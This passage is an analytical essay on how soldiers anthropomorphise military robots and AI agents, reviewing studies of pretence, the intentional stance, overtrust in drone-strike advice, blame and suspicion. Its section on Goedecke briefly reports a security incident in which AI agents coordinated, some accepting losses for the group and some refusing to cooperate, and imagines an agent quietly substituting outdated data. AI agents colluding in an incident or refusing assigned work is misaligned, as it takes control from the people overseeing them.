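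Armies have most reason to care about how a course changes operators' behaviour. A useful course would make an operator more likely to check a drone's coordinates, or less surprised when a vehicle drives into a pond, even if the operator still called the machine stubborn. A course that changed only the vocabulary could make matters worse, since instructors would lose an easy way to notice what a crew expects its machine to do.

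## Belief, figure of speech or working assumption

A supply vehicle edges towards one side of a track, and a soldier says, "It wants to go left." The soldier may believe that the vehicle has a desire, or may be using a figure of speech. The soldier may also be playing along with a character the crew has invented, or using "wants" as a quick way to predict the next turn. The soldier would treat the vehicle differently in each case. Most of the evidence about what people mean by such remarks comes from civilians, and the best military evidence is still the interviews with bomb-disposal operators.

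### Four ways to mean it

A soldier who means the remark literally thinks the vehicle has a desire, as a mule might. This soldier should expect the vehicle to try again after someone steers it back, and has some reason to feel bad about stopping it.

A soldier who says a vehicle "wants to go left" as a metaphor means something else, perhaps that the left track is slipping and turning the vehicle that way. If asked, the soldier could name the fault, and would deal with it by adjusting the track. People who say that a hinge "wants" oil are also speaking figuratively, and don't feel sorry for it.

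People talk to social robots even though they know the robots are machines. In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2022) argue that this is pretence, and that people treat such a robot as they treat a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. Michelangelo's *David* is a block of marble, a statue of a man and, in the viewer's imagination, a warrior about to fight Goliath. A robot is likewise a machine, a depiction and an imagined character, and people can switch quickly between these views. In one recorded exchange, an armless robot said "Cheers!" to a Danish woman, who raised her glass and answered in English. She then turned to a companion and spoke Danish, which would have been rude in front of a real English-speaking guest.

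The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The design stance, by contrast, predicts a system from what it was built to do. Someone who pays for one snack at a vending machine expects one, and if two fall out, concludes that the machine is faulty. The design stance is little use against a chess program, because a human opponent can't follow the program's calculations. The opponent can still predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and asking what a good player would do in its position. Dennett wrote that his definition of intentional systems "does not say that intentional systems really have beliefs and desires", only that ascribing them helps people explain and predict. A soldier can therefore take this stance toward a vehicle without deciding whether it wants anything.

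The differences show up in situations where the soldier has to do more than talk:

| What the soldier means | If someone seriously asks whether the vehicle wants anything | If it turns right instead | If someone has to send it into a minefield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal belief | Says yes | Thinks it changed its mind | Has a moral reason to hesitate |
| Metaphor | Says no and names the fault | Looks for another fault | Considers only cost and usefulness |
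| Pretence | Says no, perhaps with a joke | Adds to the character's story | Sends it and may mourn the character |
| Intentional stance | Has no need to answer | Tries another desire or another method | Considers only cost and usefulness |

### Whether people can attribute a desire without believing in it

Researchers who study robots often say that people can attribute mental states to a machine without taking a position on whether those states are real. Datteri (2025), in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, argues that this makes little sense on a plausible definition of "attribute". If attributing a transistor to a robot means believing that it has one inside, then attributing a desire to it means believing that it has a desire. People can say things they don't mean literally, but it is hard to see how they could believe something non-literally.

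On this definition, only a soldier who means the remark literally attributes a desire to the vehicle. A soldier who speaks metaphorically believes something about a track, and one who is pretending believes only that the vehicle wants to go left in the crew's story. A soldier who takes the intentional stance accepts an assumption for a purpose, as a mathematician may assume a premise to see what follows from it. Datteri treats this as a decision about how to gain knowledge, not a belief about the robot.

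The argument depends on its definition of attribution, and Datteri accepts that researchers could keep the usual claim if they offered a different one. But the argument does expose a weakness in the evidence. Most experiments on anthropomorphism record what people say or which boxes they tick, and researchers can't tell from these answers which of the four things people mean.

The difference may well not affect how soldiers predict a robot's behaviour, but it could affect how they think the robot should be treated. Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke, whom Datteri quotes, knew of no evidence that people's views on whether a robot's mental states are real affect how well they predict its behaviour. Dennett similarly held that two people who ascribe the same beliefs to a system will make the same predictions, whatever they think is inside it. Two soldiers could still agree about where a vehicle will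 turn and disagree about whether it is wrong to destroy it.

In the pilot study *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) asked 66 Swedish speakers to choose the statement that best matched their view of today's robots. Forty-seven (71.2%) chose the statement that robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions, 16 (24.2%) said they didn't know, and three (4.5%) said that robots have them. When asked whether robots could ever have thoughts and intentions, 12 said yes.

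Participants then considered 15 claims about thinking, such as whether insects can think, and answered the question about possible robots again. Sixty of the 66 gave the same answer. Thellman and colleagues tentatively take this as a sign that the answers were beliefs, since people revise working assumptions more easily. The evidence is weak because participants had little reason to change their minds and could remember what they had said a few minutes earlier.

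The study suggests that literal belief is rare, at least when people consider robots in general. It offers less evidence about a soldier who has spent four months with one machine. Datteri cites research in which the same person may spontaneously describe a robot in mental terms and then, on reflection, deny that it has a mind. Brain scans by Waytz and colleagues suggested that people who see a mind in a gadget may be doing more than using a metaphor, but the scans don't show whether those people literally believe it, because someone who pretends or takes the intentional stance also has to think about minds.

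### The operators who said both

All the bomb-disposal operators Carpenter interviewed defined a robot as a tool or a machine, but many also spoke of theirs as if it were alive, which makes them a good test of whether such talk reflects belief.

The operators do not seem to have literally believed that their robots had human traits. They said they would always send the robot before a person. Only Brady admitted some reluctance, and he was thinking of the trouble of learning another robot's quirks. If he had thought that Elly wanted to survive, he would have had a better reason to hesitate. But we have only the operators' own accounts of their decisions.

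Metaphor explains the wording of the complaints about robots that spun in circles or lost contact, but not why Brady coaxed Elly with "C'mon honey" as it took a bomb apart. A mechanic who calls an engine thirsty is only describing it, but Brady was talking to the robot.

Pretence explains more of the interviews, including the coaxing, the names and the sign accusing a man of killing his robot. It also explains how Jed could say that a robot had "given its life", add that it was just a machine, and then call it a "poor little fella". Clark and Fischer describe an experiment in which 150 students watched a funeral scene from the film *Steel Magnolias*. About a fifth of them cried, although they presumably knew that the actress had not lost a daughter. Jed may have felt equally real sadness for a character, while his relief was about an actual bomb that had missed his team.

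People also differ in how willing they are to pretend, which could be why one of Jed's teams named its robots and another did not. Clark and Fischer report that 78% of visitors returned a robot's greeting in the lobby of a Danish concert hall, but only 40% of people returned a robotic wheelchair's greeting in a laboratory.

Applying Clark and Fischer's theory to bomb disposal robots stretches it, because they write about social robots and class military weapons as non-social machines. Nobody designed a tracked vehicle with a gripper to depict a person, but a prop doesn't have to look like what it stands for. A crew can decide that its robot is Danielle, just as a child can decide that a toy block is a boy and a marble is his mother.

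A more serious problem is that the pretence theory can explain almost anything an operator might say. Under the theory, "tool" describes the machine and "hero" describes the character, so he can call the robot either one. The same problem affects some of the evidence for the theory. Clark and Fischer cite a study of 90 children and teenagers who met a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said it had feelings and 89% said a person could sell it. They explain this by saying that the character has the feelings and the machine is for sale. But people also sell dogs without concluding that a dog's feelings belong to an imaginary character.

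Malle and Zhao (2023) point out that the theory sometimes claims that robots are depictions and sometimes that people see them as depictions. Only the second claim is about what soldiers think. Pisaneschi and Datteri (2024), in *Human-robot interaction as a make-believe play*, argue that other attitudes could explain the same puzzle. Asking the operators might not help. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, suspects that people's reports of how they think about robots are often incomplete or inaccurate, so Jed may not have known which of the four he meant.

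The intentional stance explains little in these interviews, probably because the operators steered the robots themselves and so seldom had to guess a robot's goals. A pilot whose drone chooses its own manoeuvres does have to guess, so words that may be closer to pretence in a bomb-disposal team may be closer to a working assumption in a cockpit.

### Taking a robot's advice about whom to kill

People may reveal more by how they use a machine's advice than by what they say about it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied this behavior in two simulations of drone warfare. Participants saw eight aerial images, one at a time for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had and rate their confidence.

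A robot then gave its opinion. It had introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could keep or change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The experimenters had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and gave them no feedback on their accuracy during the task.

In the first experiment, 135 people from a university interacted with a humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their answer 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. Having the robot in the room made no detectable difference to how often they changed their answers.

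The second experiment tested the effect of human-likeness on 423 people online. One group met the animated humanoid, which talked, gestured and made faces. Another met a plain, camera-equipped machine that spoke the same lines. A third met the same machine, but it explained the task aloud and gave its verdicts only in a text box.

| Robot | Changed answer when it disagreed |
|---|---|
| Humanoid that talked and gestured | 67.9% |
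| Plain machine that talked | 68.9% |
| Plain machine with a text box | 65.1% |

Human-likeness therefore added about three percentage points to a rate that was already close to two-thirds, and adding a humanoid body to speech did not raise it further. Across all three groups, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3% when the robot disagreed, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

Most of this deference evidently doesn't require a human-like machine. But although the two designs were very different, participants rated the humanoid only slightly more human-like (2.61 out of 5) than the machine with the text box (2.30). Holbrook and colleagues suggest that the demanding task may have led participants to see something human in all the robots. If so, the experiment can't show how people would treat a machine in which they saw nothing human.

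It isn't a pure case of automation bias either, because the participants couldn't check the robot's answer once the symbol had gone. Those who gave way had been less sure of their first answer (about 49 out of 100 in the first experiment) than those who stuck to it (66). In the second experiment, they also thought the robot was better at the task than they were. It is reasonable to give way to an apparently better judge when unsure, and the participants' mistake was to think the robot was a better judge. The study had no human adviser for comparison, so it also can't show that people defer more to a robot than to a confident stranger.

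People who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to defer to it. Such a rating could count as anthropomorphism, since intelligence is a mental quality, but people also call a good search program intelligent without supposing that it wants anything. Removing the face and voice from an army's targeting system would therefore probably prevent few bad strikes. Showing analysts how often the system is wrong and giving them a way to check it seems more promising.

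### Blame for a strike

Blame is a better test of whether people treat a machine as someone who can do wrong. In three surveys for *AI in the Sky*, Malle and colleagues (2019) described a military dilemma to members of the public. A missile strike on a terrorist compound would endanger a child, while calling it off would risk a terrorist attack. The decision fell to a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent.

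Seventy-two per cent of respondents were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, but only 51% about the drone. Those who did judge the machines held them to the same standard as the pilot, and more than 80% said that the strike should go ahead. But they blamed the machines and the pilot differently for launching or cancelling it. The researchers' explanation is that people see a human pilot as part of a chain of command, which can justify the pilot's actions, and are less likely to see a machine that way.

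These answers show that respondents were willing to treat a machine as a moral agent, at least in a story. Automation bias can't explain this, because they had no advice to accept. The answers are compatible with pretence as well as literal belief, since people also blame the villain of a novel. The gap between 72% and 51% suggests that the description matters, perhaps because "AI agent" brings to mind a decision-maker and "drone" an aircraft.

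### Suspicion of a generous robot

Someone who sees intentions in a machine may trust it less. In *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) asked 664 Americans to imagine looking for a parking space in an unfamiliar area. In the scenario, a robot or a man points out a free space and, in half the cases, offers $10 to anyone who parks there. Participants saw a picture of either the man or one of five robots, which ranged from the small, simple Jibo to a near-perfect copy of a man.

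The $10 offer made people more suspicious. Their average rating of hidden motives and risks rose from about 3.1 to 4.55 on a seven-point scale, and this suspicion made them less likely to park. When people explained the robots' behaviour in their own words, they referred more often to what a robot wanted or intended if it had offered money, and more often to its programming or its job if it had not. The robots' looks made no reliable difference to how often people gave mental explanations.

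This result fits the idea that people look for a mind when a machine does something unexpected. It also suggests that someone can move from the design stance to the intentional stance within minutes, which is easier to understand if the mental explanation is a working assumption rather than a settled belief. But the result depends on how researchers classify the explanations. Lebrun and colleagues counted "it was programmed to" as mechanical, whereas an earlier study counted such remarks as references to intentional behaviour.

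The researchers expected people to be more suspicious of agents they saw as more human, but found the opposite. This is probably because the questionnaire's total score for anthropomorphism includes ratings such as "warm" and "trustworthy" and is lowered by ratings of "creepy". A high score therefore partly means that people liked the agent, which would make them less suspicious of it. Participants rated the real man among the least sociable of the six. On the group of questions that included "human-like" and "alive", higher ratings went with slightly more suspicion, as the researchers had predicted.

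Suspicion works against automation bias. If a targeting program suddenly shows an analyst an unusually easy target, asking what the program is "up to" could lead the analyst to check the source. Anthropomorphism can therefore make uncritical acceptance less likely, although a stranger's offer of $10 is very different from a recommendation by an army's own software.

### When the human model is right

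Whether a soldier is wrong to say that a robot "wants" something depends on what the soldier means. If the soldier believes it literally, the belief is false if the machine has no desires. A soldier may instead be taking the intentional stance, which means treating the robot as if it had beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. This can't be false, but it is unhelpful when the predictions are wrong. A soldier who is only pretending makes a mistake by acting on the imagined character's needs and neglecting the machine's, for instance by coaxing a robot that has a damaged cable.

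In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke (2026) argues that people can better predict what agents built on language models will do by thinking of them as broadly like people than as ordinary programs. The essay followed a security incident in which many AI agents worked together. Some planned while others carried out the plans, some accepted losses for the good of the group, and some argued or refused to cooperate. Someone who thinks of agents as broadly like people would expect all of these behaviours, since the agents learned from human writing, while someone who thinks of them as ordinary programs would need a separate explanation for each.

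Suppose a headquarters asks six agents to produce a movement plan by 6 a.m., and the one that handles bridges can't open the database of weight limits. An officer who thinks of it as an ordinary program expects an error message. A second officer thinks of it as a keen lieutenant with a deadline, and expects it to ask another agent or use last year's figures. The second officer therefore checks where the weight limits came from, finds they are a year old, and keeps a tank off a weakened bridge.

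Goedecke doesn't claim that this requires the agent to be conscious. People say that Amazon "wants" something or that Hamlet fears acting rashly, and "protecting its king" explains a move by the chess program Stockfish better than a description of its arithmetic does. Goedecke adds that nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious, so even a literal belief that they are isn't obviously false.

The chess example supports a narrower conclusion than the essay draws. Stockfish pursues a goal extremely well, so an opponent can predict it by looking for the best move. A prediction based on how people play would often be wrong, because people overlook moves that the program finds. Dennett's stance requires only that a system pursue its goals sensibly, not that it otherwise resemble a person. The agents' cooperation is better evidence of human-likeness, but Goedecke mostly explains it after the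 event. A theory that can explain why some agents cooperated and others refused also needs to predict which agents will do which. Goedecke does cite writing from 2009 and credits it with anticipating coordinated, self-sacrificing agents.

### When the human model is wrong

Johnson argues, by contrast, that human terms falsely equate two very different kinds of intelligence and hide how brittle AI can be. The clearest danger is that an AI will fail in a way no competent person would, as the Anthropic model did when it failed a ten-second task despite completing a 30-hour one.

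Suppose AI agents write a 25-step plan for a headquarters, and an officer has time to check five steps. The officer checks the five hardest, such as the timing of a river crossing in bad weather, which would be sensible if a captain had written the plan. The agents get all five right, but in a trivial step they send the convoy to refuel at Tank Creek, which is a stream. The officer misses the error after assuming that agents able to time a river crossing can also tell a stream from a fuel depot, as a person could.

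In the first example, the officer needed to know what an agent would try to do when something blocked it, and in the second, what it would get right. Thinking of the agent as human may be a good way to predict what it will attempt but a poor way to judge its competence. An officer who takes the intentional stance can use it for the first purpose and drop it for the second. This is harder for someone who literally believes the agent is a kind of colleague, because a colleague's successes are normally evidence of what the colleague can do.

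### Responsibility, risk and the enemy

The moral dangers also depend on how literally soldiers think of an AI agent as human. Johnson worries that if soldiers hold the agent responsible for its actions, the people who designed it or fought alongside it will feel less responsible. Those people may use it as a scapegoat when something goes wrong, and a court might find it harder to decide who is responsible for a war crime.

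People don't have to make that mistake. Clark and Fischer suggest that a student may blame a robot tutor for an error but hold the school or the manufacturer responsible. Goedecke compares AI agents to overenthusiastic interns. Their employer would have to answer for any damage they did, even though interns have minds of their own. An army can hold a commander responsible in the same way. The risk is greater when several people share a decision, because the analyst, the officer and the contractor can all blame the machine.

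Anthropomorphism is also only one way to lose a sense of responsibility. Johnson describes automation bias as seeing AI agents as more capable and intelligent than they are, which is close to anthropomorphism. But most of the people who received a verdict in a text box also deferred to it. An analyst can hand over a decision in the same way without seeing the system as someone to blame.

Another worry is that soldiers will take risks for machines. Johnson expects the stress of war to encourage bonds with AI agents, and thinks soldiers may see their machine teammates as more deserving of protection than a human enemy. Johnson acknowledges an objection from the article's reviewers that soldiers in all-human teams also put their own side first, but replies that valuing a machine above a person is morally worse.

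If soldiers are mostly pretending, this danger should be small. In an example invented by Clark and Fischer, a woman sees a forklift truck crush a man's arm and rushes to help him. If the truck had hit the robot Asimo, she would have taken her time and told its owner. The example is hypothetical, but it agrees with what the bomb-disposal operators said about sending robots first. However, a soldier under fire has much less time than this woman to remember that a robot is a machine.

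The most speculative of these concerns is that soldiers will see their enemies as less human. Johnson reasons that if things seem more human when we want to understand and connect with them, people should seem less human when we don't. Power can have this effect because powerful people depend less on others. In one study the article cites, people in a position of power were more inclined to treat subordinates as a means to an end. Soldiers with an overwhelming advantage in machines might come to see their opponents the same way.

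But the article reports that drone pilots often form deep emotional bonds with the people they target, and that many suffer long-term psychological harm like that of soldiers in traditional combat. Distance and power evidently don't always remove the sense that an enemy is human. Dehumanisation may also occur without anthropomorphism, as when software reduces people to data. None of this evidence shows that seeing a robot as a friend makes a soldier think less of the enemy.

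Johnson concedes that the evidence of anthropomorphism leading to riskier behaviour and accidents is "anecdotal" and doesn't justify a ban on human-like design. Johnson instead recommends training, monitoring and clear human responsibility.
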